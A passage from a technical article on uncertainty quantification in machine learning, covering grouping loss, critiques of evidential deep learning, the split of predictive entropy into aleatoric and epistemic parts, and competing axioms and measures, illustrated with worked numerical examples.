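The grouping loss is hard to measure because nobody observes the true probabilities. Perez-Lebel and colleagues take inputs with similar scores, divide them into regions using the network's internal features, and compare how often the predictions are right in each region. If predictions with a score of 0.7 are right 60% of the time in one region and 80% in another, there is some grouping loss. The method doesn't detect variation within a region, so it estimates a lower bound on the loss.

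They tested 15 image classifiers, trained on ordinary photographs, on ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of objects. Most had substantial grouping loss, even after recalibration. Recalibrated ConvNeXt was well calibrated overall but strongly overconfident for some images and underconfident for others. They found little or no grouping loss on the standard ImageNet test images.

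A language model that sorted questions by topic showed the same pattern, with measurable grouping loss on five topics missing from its training data but none on the five it had trained on. These results suggest that the problem is worst under distribution shift. But the method gives only a lower bound, so the standard images could still have some undetected grouping loss.

### Reading the source from the input

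A person can often identify the source of uncertainty by looking at the input x. A doctor may notice that a photograph is blurred, or that it comes from a camera the hospital did not use to collect the training data. A computer program could do the same, for instance by measuring how much a new photograph resembles the training photographs. This is consistent with the argument, because the information comes from x and not from the score.

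The score can also be a useful clue to the cause of uncertainty, but the inference depends on how common each cause is in that setting. Suppose a hospital reviews 100 photographs with scores near 0.5 and finds that 90 were blurred. A doctor could reasonably guess that the next photograph with such a score is blurred too. If the hospital then buys a better camera and begins to treat a new group of patients, most scores near 0.5 might instead reflect a lack of data, and the same guess would usually be wrong even though the scores had not changed.

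### Training a network to report Q

Because the mean of Q may leave out too much, evidential deep learning has a network output Q itself. Gillis and Trappenberg date the approach to 2018 work by Sensoy and colleagues. According to *probly* (2026), a paper on uncertainty-aware machine learning, it appeals mainly because training or running many models takes so much computation. An evidential network needs only one run to produce a second-order distribution for an input.

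With two classes, the network outputs two numbers, α and β, which define a Beta distribution. Outputs of 8 and 2 give "diseased" a probability of 0.8, and so do outputs of 800 and 200, but the first pair totals 10 and the second 1,000. Researchers interpret the total as an amount of evidence, and *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) describes how a higher total indicates lower epistemic uncertainty. With more classes, the network outputs one number per class, and these define a Dirichlet distribution.

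Two outputs are enough to represent the mean and width of Q. Training the network to give the right width is difficult because each training photograph usually has only one label. Under any Q, the probability that this label is "diseased" is the mean of Q. Beta(1, 1) and Beta(500, 500) both give "diseased" a probability of 0.5, so one label is not evidence for either over the other.

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) prove in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* that minimising the loss of the mean does not determine which Dirichlet distribution a network learns, because many Dirichlet distributions have the same mean and therefore the same loss. When they trained a network this way 40 times on the same 1,000 examples, from different random starting weights, the values of α and β varied widely.

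Most evidential classifiers instead minimise the average loss over Q. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, show why this rewards false certainty. Log loss is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the loss at the mean is never greater than the average loss:

L(mean of Q, y) ≤ average of L(θ, y) over Q

A network can therefore replace any Q with a point mass (a distribution with all its weight on one value) at the mean of Q without increasing the loss. For either label, the average log loss is 1 nat under Beta(1, 1), 0.694 under Beta(500, 500) and 0.693 when all the weight is on 0.5. A learner that has seen no data and accurately reports its uncertainty as Beta(1, 1) has the highest loss of the three.

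Bengs and colleagues analyse a repeated coin toss, which is equivalent to a stack of photographs with the same features. In the earlier example, seven eighths of the photographs were diseased, and Bayesian inference gave Beta(8, 2) after eight photographs and the much narrower Beta(71, 11) after eighty. The Q with the lowest average loss is a point mass at 7/8 in both cases, so the network's output represents complete certainty about the probability of disease even after eight photographs.

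They require that, under a suitable loss, the uncertainty in the best Q should tend to fall as the sample grows, and that Q should converge to a point mass at the true probability as the sample size approaches infinity. The average loss fails the first requirement because the uncertainty is zero from the start.

### Adding a penalty for certainty

For each training example, many evidential methods add a penalty, λ × KL(Q ‖ uniform), which grows as Q becomes more concentrated. Bengs and colleagues prove that this does not solve the problem. If the weight λ is too small, the best Q stays at or near a point mass, however few labels there are. If λ is too large, Q stays spread out even with unlimited data.

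For log loss and photographs with the same features, we can calculate the best Q directly. The general solution gives each θ a density proportional to exp(−average loss/λ). If f is the share of photographs that show disease, this is

θ^(f/λ) × (1 − θ)^((1−f)/λ)

which is the Beta distribution with α = 1 + f/λ and β = 1 + (1 − f)/λ. The number of photographs does not appear in it. With λ = 0.1 and 70% diseased, the best Q is Beta(8, 4). For ten photographs, that happens to be exactly the Bayesian answer from a flat prior. For a thousand, the Bayesian answer is Beta(701, 301), with a standard deviation of 0.014, while the penalised loss still gives Beta(8, 4), with a standard deviation of 0.131.

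The engineer could correct this by setting λ to one divided by the number of photographs. Bengs and colleagues discuss letting λ fall with the sample size, but object that the engineer would then control the uncertainty from outside. Real photographs also differ in how many similar examples the training set contains, so each would need its own λ. To choose those values, the engineer would already need to know how much evidence there was for each photograph, which the network was supposed to estimate.

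In simulations with ten tosses of a fair coin, the entropy of the best Q was 0 bits with λ = 0.00001, 7.4 bits with λ = 0.1 and 9.96 bits with λ = 10, close to the maximum of 9.97. With λ = 0.1, the entropy fell to 1.6 bits after 100,000 tosses, as we would expect if the penalty counted once for the whole sample instead of once per label as in the analysed loss. Whichever way the penalty was counted, the choice of λ had a large effect on the entropy.

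These proofs cover the losses that researchers had proposed by 2022, and Bengs and colleagues acknowledged that another kind of loss might work. They reached a more general negative conclusion a year later in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023). Suppose a learner believes Q but reports a possibly different distribution R, and the loss L depends on R and the label. The learner's expected loss is

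E[L(R, Y)] = Σ_y m(y) L(R, y)

where m is the mean of Q. Nothing else about Q affects the result. A learner who believes Beta(1, 1) and one who believes Beta(500, 500) therefore expect the same loss from every possible report. If honesty were the only best choice for the first learner, reporting Beta(1, 1) would also be the only best choice for the second, who would have to lie. A loss can still avoid punishing honesty, as the log loss of the mean does, but then any other report with the same mean is equally good.

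Bengs and colleagues attribute the problem to the training data, which contain only labels, while the network has to predict a distribution over probabilities. They conclude that learning Q probably requires a Bayesian approach, with a prior that influences the answer. Pairs of labels for the same photograph would supply some of the missing information, because the chance that both are "diseased" is one third under Beta(1, 1) and about one quarter under Beta(500, 500).

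### What evidential networks measure instead

Jürgens and colleagues tested this in practice with data in which the true probability of the positive class rose from 0.5 to 0.9 and fell back again as the input went from 0 to 0.5. For comparison, they trained an ordinary network on 100 fresh samples and recorded how much its predictions varied at each input. When evidential networks minimised the average loss over Q without a penalty, Q had far too little spread, and α and β were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. A penalty made Q wider, but its spread still did not match the variation in the ordinary networks' predictions, especially at inputs beyond 0.5, where there was no training data.

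Jürgens and colleagues compare the penalty to a fixed budget of uncertainty for the whole training set. The weight λ determines the size of the budget, so the amount of uncertainty at any one input has no absolute meaning. The network may still assign more uncertainty to some inputs than to others, and many applications, such as detecting inputs unlike the training data, need only a ranking. They suggest that this probably explains why evidential methods often perform well on such tasks.

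*Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar view from a broader analysis of the training objectives and experiments on real datasets. The researchers report that the estimated epistemic uncertainty does not vanish even with infinite data, just as the Beta(8, 4) never narrows. They interpret evidential networks as working more like detectors of unfamiliar inputs, and succeeding despite measuring uncertainty poorly.

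Some researchers accept the criticism but still use the method as a heuristic. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which estimates items' relevance from users' clicks, penalizes certainty and uses early stopping to end training before Q collapses to a point. The width of Q then depends partly on λ and on when the engineer stops training. That width may still help to rank items by uncertainty, but a total of 10 does not mean that the network has seen the equivalent of ten examples.

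## Splitting entropy into average noise and disagreement

Because a network trained on single labels cannot easily learn the width of Q, most researchers obtain Q from several models or several runs of one model. They then split the entropy of the averaged prediction into the average entropy of the separate predictions and a remainder that measures how much those predictions disagree. The two parts add up exactly to the total. Researchers usually call the average entropy "aleatoric" and the disagreement "epistemic", but the split alone does not justify those names.

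### Deriving the identity

Let θ be one plausible predictive distribution, which gives class k the probability θₖ, and let m be the mean of Q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far θ lies from m:

KL(θ ‖ m) = Σₖ θₖ log₂ (θₖ / mₖ) = −H(θ) − Σₖ θₖ log₂ mₖ

Now average both sides over Q. The average of θₖ is mₖ, so the last sum becomes the entropy of m:

E[KL(θ ‖ m)] = H(m) − E[H(θ)]

Rearranging gives the identity:

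H(m) = E[H(θ)] + E[KL(θ ‖ m)]

total entropy = conditional entropy + mutual information

Total entropy is the uncertainty about the label given only the averaged prediction. Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if we learned which θ was correct. Mutual information is the difference between them, so it measures how much knowing θ would help to predict the label. It is also the average divergence of the plausible predictions from their mean. A divergence is never negative, so the conditional entropy cannot exceed the total, and the two are equal only when Q has all its weight on one prediction.

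Suppose two networks examine a photograph, and their outputs for "diseased" are 0.9 and 0.1. The average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each output has an entropy of 0.469 bits, so the conditional entropy is 0.469 and the mutual information is 0.531 bits. The divergences give the same figure, since each network's output lies

0.9 log₂ (0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂ (0.1/0.5) = 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.531 bits

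from the average. If both networks had output 0.5, the total would still be 1 bit, but the conditional entropy would be 1 and the mutual information 0.

### The same split with variances

Variance divides in a similar way. Let Y be 1 for a diseased eye and 0 for a healthy one. The law of total variance, which earlier measured the value of a missing feature, also works with θ, the probability of disease, in place of that feature:

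m(1 − m) = E[θ(1 − θ)] + Var(θ)

The average of θ(1 − θ) corresponds to the conditional entropy, and the variance of θ to the mutual information. The table shows both identities applied to the two pairs of networks and to the five networks from the first section, whose outputs ranged from 0.75 to 0.95.

| Outputs for "diseased" | Entropy: total = noise + disagreement (bits) | Variance: total = noise + disagreement |
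|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 1 = 0.469 + 0.531 | 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1 = 1 + 0 | 0.25 = 0.25 + 0 |
| 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75 | 0.610 = 0.580 + 0.030 | 0.1275 = 0.1225 + 0.005 |

For three or more classes, *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (Belaid, Rabus and Hüllermeier, 2026) follows earlier work by Sale and colleagues in treating each class as a separate yes-or-no question and adding up the variances.

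Noise can be the larger part of the entropy while disagreement is the larger part of the variance. If the outputs are 0.88 and 0.12, the entropy divides into 0.529 bits of noise and 0.471 bits of disagreement, but the variance divides into 0.106 of noise and 0.144 of disagreement. A rule such as "collect more data if most of the uncertainty is epistemic" would therefore lead to different decisions depending on the measure.

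*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) argues that the loss function should determine how uncertainty is measured. It defines uncertainty as the loss a person expects from the best available action, given their beliefs. This is the entropy for someone who reports probabilities under log loss, and the variance for someone who predicts a number under squared error.

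### From designing experiments to naming uncertainties

Mutual information entered statistics as a way to evaluate experiments, which Lindley proposed in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956). He built on Shannon's work and measured information relative to a prior distribution over the unknown parameters. His measure suited experiments that aim to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision.

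In this form, the mutual information is the expected fall in the entropy of the belief about the parameters. Suppose a doctor is sure that one of the two disagreeing networks gives the correct probability but has no idea which, an uncertainty of 1 bit. If the eye turns out to be diseased, the network with the output of 0.9 becomes nine times as plausible as the other, and the uncertainty about the networks falls to 0.469 bits. If the eye is healthy, the other network becomes nine times as plausible instead. Either way the doctor gains 0.531 bits. This equals the mutual information calculated from the predictions, because learning the label reduces uncertainty about the networks by as much as learning the correct network would reduce uncertainty about the label.

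Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) used this symmetry to make the calculation practical in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*. Lindley's form requires a new posterior for every combination of candidate input and possible label, so 1,000 unlabelled photographs and two classes would require 2,000 posteriors. It also requires the entropy of the parameters, which is hard to compute when there are many parameters and poorly defined for the models they studied, which have infinitely many. The entropies of the predictions are computed over the classes alone and require only the current posterior. Houlsby and colleagues named their method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD) because it selects inputs where the averaged prediction is uncertain but the individual parameter settings give confident predictions.

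Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, applied the method to neural networks for images. They called the uncertainty that BALD captures epistemic, and used aleatoric for noise that cannot be explained away. They also noted that an ordinary network corresponds to a Q with all its weight on one prediction. The mutual information is then zero for every photograph, however unfamiliar, so all of the network's entropy falls under the noise term of the identity.

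*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) gives both the entropy and variance identities, and labels one part of each aleatoric and the other epistemic. The networks in the paper predicted continuous quantities instead of classes, but the algebra is the same.

Wimmer and colleagues note that Houlsby and colleagues used mutual information to reduce uncertainty about the parameters, while later authors use it to measure uncertainty about the label. The formula allows both uses because mutual information is symmetric.

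### How methods supply Q

The identity holds for any Q, so it doesn't determine how to construct Q. Dropout, deep ensembles and the Laplace approximation each do this differently.

With dropout, Q consists of the predictions from repeated runs of one network. Gal and colleagues take the entropy of the average prediction and subtract the average entropy of the separate runs. The variance identity needs only the mean and standard deviation of the runs, so we can apply it to the healthy eyes in the retinal study by Leibig and colleagues. For the eye with a mean of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 0.27, the total variance is 0.218, and disagreement contributes 0.073, about a third. For the eye with a mean of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.14, disagreement contributes about 9%. These shares depend partly on the dropout rate, which the engineer chooses.

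The members of a deep ensemble are complete networks, and training them takes so much compute that most ensembles have only five to ten. Wimmer and colleagues warn that such small samples miss the less likely predictions in Q, which affects the epistemic estimate most. Part of this error is easy to calculate. If the members were independent draws from Q, their variance would on average be 20% smaller than that of Q with five members and 10% smaller with ten, while the average noise would be unbiased.

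The Laplace approximation starts from a single trained network and places a Gaussian distribution around its weights, with a width set by the curvature of the loss. If changing a weight barely affects the loss, many values of it remain plausible and the Gaussian is wide in that direction. The engineer then draws several sets of weights and runs the photograph through each. These networks are all variations on one solution, whereas the members of a deep ensemble may have reached quite different ones. Wimmer and colleagues tested both methods on drawings of rectangles that became steadily more square, and so more ambiguous. The deep ensemble behaved roughly as they expected, with mainly the aleatoric part rising, but with the Laplace approximation most of the estimated uncertainty was epistemic.

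The choice of posterior approximation can change the split even when the data and the model stay the same. In one experiment, Depeweg and colleagues drew 750 training examples from three clusters, with few examples between them and noise that varied with the input. They compared several approximations with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that they treat as the gold standard. Their preferred approximation gave a split similar to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's, with high epistemic uncertainty where data were scarce. But as they lowered α, a setting that controls the approximation, from 1 towards 0, where the method becomes the widely used variational Bayes, the epistemic part vanished and more of the variation counted as noise.

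The same set of predictions can form Q in several ways. Belaid and colleagues study classifiers that judge whether two inputs belong to the same class. To classify a new input, the program compares it with many labelled examples, called anchors, and each comparison gives class probabilities. With ten decision trees and 300 anchors, this produces 3,000 predictions for one input. The researchers can average over the anchors and keep ten predictions, average over the trees and keep 300, or keep all 3,000. These choices give the same overall average and the same total entropy, but a different Q.

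A small example with two trees and two anchors shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the probabilities of disease are:

| | Anchor A | Anchor B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Tree 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The total entropy is 1 bit. If Q consists of the tree averages, 0.6 and 0.4, the mutual information is 0.029 bits. With the anchor averages, 0.8 and 0.2, it is 0.278 bits, and with all four predictions it is 0.325 bits. The epistemic share therefore ranges from 3% to 33%, depending on whether and how the same four predictions are averaged first. Averaging before the split can only move uncertainty from disagreement to noise or leave the split unchanged, because it can hide differences between predictions.

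All of these methods are difficult to use with large language models. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, by Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), notes that ensembles require training several models, dropout requires a suitable architecture, and the Laplace approximation requires training data that is usually unavailable. The paper instead estimates both parts from one run of an unmodified model. Its epistemic estimate is the squared length of the gradient, which measures how much small changes in the weights would affect the prediction. Its aleatoric estimate is p(1 − p), where p is the model's output.

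The method assumes that p equals the mean of Q, which the researchers acknowledge is incorrect in practice. Even if it were correct, p(1 − p) would be the total variance, which exceeds the aleatoric part by Var(θ). For the networks with outputs of 0.9 and 0.1, the aleatoric estimate would be 0.25 instead of 0.09. The error is small when the plausible predictions are close together. The scale of the epistemic estimate is also arbitrary, because the method sets the unknown variance of the weights to 1. The estimate can therefore be used to rank inputs, but not to calculate what share of the total is epistemic.

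### What the parts estimate

Even if Q is exactly the Bayesian posterior, so that none of these approximations matter, the conditional entropy may not equal the noise in the labels. It is an average over the posterior, which with little data may put much of its weight on models that are badly wrong.

Bickford Smith and colleagues make this precise by considering unlimited data, which they assume would lead the learner to a single θ. The remaining uncertainty would be the entropy of the prediction under that θ. Since that θ is not yet known, this entropy has to be estimated, and the estimate with the smallest expected squared error is the average entropy over Q, which is the conditional entropy. By the same criterion, the mutual information is the best estimate of how much the prediction's entropy would fall.

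Both estimates are best only under the learner's own beliefs and a particular penalty for errors, and neither is guaranteed to be accurate. For the flat belief Beta(1, 1), for example, the average entropy is 0.721 bits, but the median entropy, 0.811 bits, minimises the expected absolute error.

To measure how far off the estimates can be, Bickford Smith and colleagues chose two problems for which they could calculate the posterior exactly. One was a fair coin, with a Beta distribution for the unknown probability of heads. The other was a normal distribution whose mean and variance were both 1, and the learner had to infer both. They drew datasets of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 observations and averaged the squared errors over 50 repetitions. With few observations, the mutual information could be a poor estimate of the long-run fall in entropy, but the error shrank as observations were added.

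We can work through the coin example by hand. The table assumes a flat prior and covers one toss that lands heads, then larger samples with equal numbers of heads and tails. Entropies are in bits.

| Tosses | Belief | Total entropy | Conditional entropy | Mutual information | Actual fall with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(2, 1) | 0.918 | 0.721 | 0.197 | −0.082 |
| 10 | Beta(6, 6) | 1 | 0.942 | 0.058 | 0 |
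| 100 | Beta(51, 51) | 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0 |
| 1,000 | Beta(501, 501) | 1 | 0.9993 | 0.0007 | 0 |

After one toss, the learner's expected reduction in uncertainty from unlimited data is 0.197 bits. Its uncertainty will actually rise by 0.082 bits, because it gives heads a probability above one half and the coin is fair. Ten tosses give a much better estimate of the noise if they split evenly, but seven heads and three tails would give a conditional entropy of 0.861 bits, below the true noise of 1 bit.

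Bickford Smith and colleagues found that mutual information was a better estimate of how much the next observation would reduce uncertainty about the parameters than of the long-run change. After one toss in the example, the next toss of the fair coin would reduce the entropy of the belief about its bias by 0.123 bits on average. The mutual information is 0.197 bits, so its error is 0.074 bits, compared with 0.279 bits for the long-run change. The researchers suggest that this may be why the measure works well for choosing which examples to label, but they do not claim that the pattern holds in every setting.

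They also object that researchers have used "aleatoric uncertainty" for several quantities that can all differ: the conditional entropy, the entropy that would remain after unlimited data, and the entropy of the process that generates the training or test data. In the staircase example, the first two are 1 bit and the last is zero.

### The noise level is uncertain too

Wimmer and colleagues argue that the problem is more fundamental than inaccurate estimates. A learner who knows nothing about θ also knows nothing about the noise, because the noise is H(θ). For a learner with the flat belief Beta(1, 1), the label might be completely predictable or as random as a fair coin toss, yet the conditional entropy is a single figure, 0.721 bits, which suggests more knowledge than the learner has. This figure is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the noise. If the true probability of disease is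 0.5, the noise is 1 bit and the estimate is too low, but if the probability is 0.99, the noise is only 0.081 bits and the estimate is far too high.

Someone who draws a coin from a mint known to make every bias between 0 and 1 equally common has the same Beta(1, 1) belief as this learner, and the same conditional entropy of 0.721 bits. In the mint's case, the figure is a well-supported fact about the average entropy of the mint's coins. The calculation cannot distinguish this knowledge from the learner's ignorance.

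The two parts therefore change together as the learner gains data, even though the true noise stays the same. Suppose a learner starts with the flat belief and is then given 1,000 photographs with the same features, ten of which show disease. The mutual information falls from 0.279 bits to less than 0.001, as it should. But the conditional entropy, which was classified as irreducible noise, also falls, from 0.721 bits to about 0.09.

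Wimmer and colleagues use this dependence to argue against adding the parts at all. In their Proposition 5, they assume that total and epistemic uncertainty are both at their maximum before learning begins, and that they have the same scale. With two classes, each would then be 1 bit, so if the total were the sum of the parts, the aleatoric part would have to be zero. But the labels may well be noisy, and then the true aleatoric uncertainty is positive and the sum is wrong.

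They conclude that, for measures of this kind, the total minus the epistemic part is at best a lower bound on the true noise. For a fair coin, this difference would start at 0 and rise towards 1 bit as the learner's ignorance disappeared. Another option is to let the parts add up to more than the total, since an ignorant learner's epistemic uncertainty already includes uncertainty about the noise. One could also stop measuring the parts on a common scale.

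The proposition is consistent with the identity because mutual information does not meet the proposition's conditions. Under the flat belief, the mutual information is 0.279 bits, well below the maximum of 1, so the conditional entropy can be positive. The argument is that three requirements conflict with one another, namely that ignorance should have the highest epistemic uncertainty, that the parts should share a scale, and that they should add up to the total. Someone who does not accept the requirement about ignorance can still treat the total as the sum of its parts.

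Wimmer and colleagues do not dispute the mathematics, and the main reply to their criticism is that the identity is exact as a statement about the learner's own beliefs. Given Q, conditional entropy is the noise the learner should expect, and mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty it should expect from discovering θ. Neither quantity measures the world, so conditional entropy can differ from the true noise without any flaw in the identity, just as a forecast can be wrong without any flaw in the rules of probability.

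Over many coins from the mint, the true noise averages 0.721 bits. After one toss, the conditional entropy is also 0.721 bits, whether the coin lands heads or tails, and this matches the average noise of the coins that landed that way. The estimate was poor for the fair coin because a learner with a flat prior treats that coin as a random draw from such a mint. If Q describes the cases that the classifier will meet, the errors cancel out over many cases, though the estimate for any one case may be far off.

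A hospital has no such assurance when Q comes from dropout or a handful of networks. If one of the two networks with outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 is correct, the noise is 0.469 bits in either case, and learning which network is correct would remove the other 0.531 bits, which come from their disagreement. If the true frequency of disease is 0.5, both networks are wrong and the noise is a full bit, so none of the disagreement is uncertainty about the label that more data could remove.

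## Whether the epistemic part should measure disagreement or ignorance

Suppose the two networks had output 1 and 0 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, and a doctor was sure that one of them was right. Q would then have half its weight on θ = 1 (certainly diseased) and half on θ = 0 (certainly healthy). This belief has a mutual information of 1 bit, the maximum for two classes, compared with 0.279 bits for the uniform belief Beta(1, 1).

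Researchers disagree about whether this ranking makes sense. As *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* explains, the two-point belief has maximal epistemic uncertainty if the term means disagreement between plausible models, because no two predictions could differ more. It has very little if the term means the number of models that remain plausible, because only two are left. (Other researchers measure how much training data lies near the input, which gives no fixed answer here.)

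### Axioms for an uncertainty measure

Wimmer and colleagues favour the ignorance view, because a doctor with the two-point belief already knows that the features determine the label. They propose six axioms, or conditions that a measure of uncertainty should satisfy:

- Non-negativity: no kind of uncertainty is ever below zero.
- Certainty: epistemic uncertainty is zero when Q has all its weight on one prediction.
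- Ignorance: epistemic and total uncertainty are highest when Q is uniform.
- Spread: spreading Q out without changing its mean never lowers epistemic or total uncertainty. In the strict version, it always raises them.
- Centring: moving Q towards equal class probabilities without changing its shape never lowers aleatoric or total uncertainty. In the strict version, it always raises them.
- Shift: moving Q without changing its shape leaves epistemic uncertainty the same.

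Mutual information satisfies non-negativity and certainty but violates the ignorance axiom, since the two-point belief scores higher than the uniform one. It also violates the shift axiom, since moving a uniform belief from the interval [0.3, 0.7] to [0.6, 1] raises its mutual information from 0.039 to 0.068 bits.

Mutual information satisfies even the strict version of the spread axiom, although Wimmer and colleagues say it breaks the axiom and Toure and Stephens (2026) repeat the claim in *Not Just How Much, But Where*. Total entropy depends only on the mean of Q, so spreading Q around the same mean does not change it. Entropy is concave, so the same spreading lowers the average entropy of the plausible predictions. Mutual information is the difference between the two, so it must rise. Wimmer and colleagues' example compares equal weights on 0.45 and 0.95 with the uniform belief, which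 changes the mean from 0.7 to 0.5 and so does not test the axiom.

The ignorance and strict spread axioms also conflict with each other, because the two-point belief is a spread-out version of the uniform belief. Suppose each θ in the uniform belief becomes 1 with probability θ and 0 otherwise. A value of 0.3 becomes 1 in 30% of cases and 0 in the other 70%, so its average is still 0.3. The result has half its weight on 0 and half on 1, which is the two-point belief. The strict spread axiom therefore requires the two-point belief to have more epistemic uncertainty than the uniform belief, but under the ignorance axiom, no belief can have more than the uniform belief.

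With the weak spread axiom, the two-point belief and the uniform belief must both have the maximum epistemic uncertainty, so *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* is wrong to infer from the axioms that the two-point belief's must be close to zero. Ranking the two-point belief below the uniform one requires giving up the spread axiom.

*Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Bengs and colleagues, 2023) avoids the conflict by changing the ignorance axiom instead. Among beliefs with no aleatoric uncertainty, where every plausible prediction gives some class a probability of 1, it assigns the highest epistemic uncertainty to the belief that divides its weight equally between the classes. With two classes, this is the two-point belief. The uniform belief still has the highest total uncertainty, although other beliefs can share that maximum.

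Toure and Stephens give a reason to doubt the shift axiom. Variance satisfies it, but the variance of a class probability with mean m cannot exceed m(1 − m). For a class with a mean probability of 0.01, the variance is at most 0.0099 even if the plausible models disagree completely, so variance can hide disagreement about rare diseases.

A small shift can matter a lot when probabilities are close to zero. A belief with equal weights on 0.49 and 0.51 has the same shape and variance (0.0001) as one with equal weights on 0.001 and 0.021. But if these are probabilities of a disease, a doctor with the second belief does not know whether it affects one patient in 1,000 or about one in 48. The mutual information is about 28 times as high for the second belief (0.0081 bits compared with 0.0003).

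### How much a label would teach

The main defence of mutual information is that it measures how much the learner would learn about θ from the next label, which is how Lindley used it in his work on experiments. A single label reveals θ exactly under the two-point belief, as Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge. Under the uniform belief, it only moves the mean from 1/2 to 2/3 or 1/3 and leaves a wide range of values plausible.

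The ranking reverses if the learner can collect more labels. A learner with the uniform belief would gain 1.03 bits about θ on average from seven labels for photographs with the same features, but a learner with the two-point belief can never gain more than 1 bit. Ignorance is closer to the information a learner would gain from many labels than to the usual mutual information, which measures the expected gain from one.

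One could also measure ignorance directly, as the entropy of the belief about θ. If θ can only be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, the uniform belief has an entropy of log₂ 11, or 3.46 bits, compared with 1 bit for the two-point belief, so the uniform belief ranks higher, as it should under the ignorance view. But this entropy depends heavily on how finely the range of θ is divided. If θ can take 101 equally spaced values instead, the entropy of the uniform belief rises to 6.66 bits, although the learner is no worse informed about the disease. The mutual information changes much less, from 0.36 to 0.29 bits.

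### When networks take shortcuts

In *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025) suggest that the two views fit different learning situations. One such situation involves shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the label in training but not in use. For example, a network might recognise cows by the grass around them and then miss a cow on a beach. When several models conflict, at most one can have found the true relationship between features and labels, so the others must rely on misleading patterns. The researchers therefore expected shortcuts to produce confident disagreement, as in the two-point belief.

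They grouped images of handwritten digits into three classes (1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9) and trained ensembles of three small networks on 10,000 images. For some ensembles, they coloured the training images red, green or blue according to class. They then tested every ensemble on black-and-white zeros, a digit none of the networks had seen, and examined the least confident 20% of predictions.

When every training image was coloured, the mutual information was near its maximum and the conditional entropy was near zero. Each network was almost certain of its prediction, but the networks usually predicted different classes. For networks trained without colour, both quantities varied widely from image to image, and few images produced complete disagreement. The networks trained on coloured images had learned little about shape. Their accuracy on colourless digits from 1 to 9 was 41%, compared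 with 97% for networks trained without colour.

The zeros were equally unfamiliar to both ensembles, but mutual information was much higher for the one that had learned the shortcut. A hospital that saw only a moderate value might wrongly conclude that an image was fairly familiar.

The researchers point out exceptions to the link between shortcuts and disagreement. Networks can all learn the same shortcut and agree, and ambiguous data can make them disagree without any shortcut. The effect was weaker when the researchers marked the class with a single coloured pixel instead of colouring the whole image. When every training image had that pixel, the networks began to agree again later in training.

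The evidence that ignorance appears when there are no shortcuts is weaker. Wide variation between images does not show that Q is spread out for any one image, and three networks are too few to show the shape of Q.

### Rival measures on the same beliefs

Changing the measure might seem an easier way to settle the dispute. One alternative is the variance of θ. Another comes from Sale and colleagues, who measure how far Q is from the nearest belief with all its weight on one prediction. They use the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies the amount of weight that has to move by how far it moves. With two classes, this is

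distance = min over q of E|θ − q|

which is the average distance of θ from its median. For the two-point belief it is 0.5.

Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, object that mutual information compares each plausible prediction with the mean of Q, which may not be close to the truth. The mean of the two-point belief is 0.5, for instance, a value that the doctor has ruled out. They compare the plausible predictions with each other instead. If θ and θ′ are independent draws from Q, their measure is

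pairwise divergence = E[KL(θ ‖ θ′)]

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, derive a whole family of measures from loss functions. Let L(q, θ) be the expected loss from predicting q when the true distribution is θ, and let m be the mean of Q. Then

epistemic = E[L(m, θ)] − E[L(θ, θ)]

This is the expected reduction in loss from learning θ before making the prediction. Log loss gives mutual information. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the class probabilities, gives twice the variance when there are two classes. Zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a correct one, gives a measure that, as far as Hofman and colleagues know, nobody in machine learning had used before.

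The same idea leads to pairwise divergence if the learner predicts with a random draw from Q instead of the mean, as in the earlier paper *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2024). With log loss, the expected reduction in loss is then the pairwise divergence.

The table applies these measures to four beliefs about θ.

| Belief about θ | Mutual information (bits) | Variance | Distance | Pairwise divergence (bits) | Zero-one measure |
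|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half on 0, half on 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | infinite | 0.5 |
| Uniform, 0 to 1 | 0.279 | 0.083 | 0.25 | 0.721 | 0.25 |
| Uniform, 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.039 | 0.013 | 0.1 | 0.080 | 0.1 |
| Uniform, 0.6 to 1 | 0.068 | 0.013 | 0.1 | 0.169 | 0 |

All five measures give the two-point belief a higher score than the uniform one, so none of them should satisfy someone who thinks epistemic uncertainty means ignorance.

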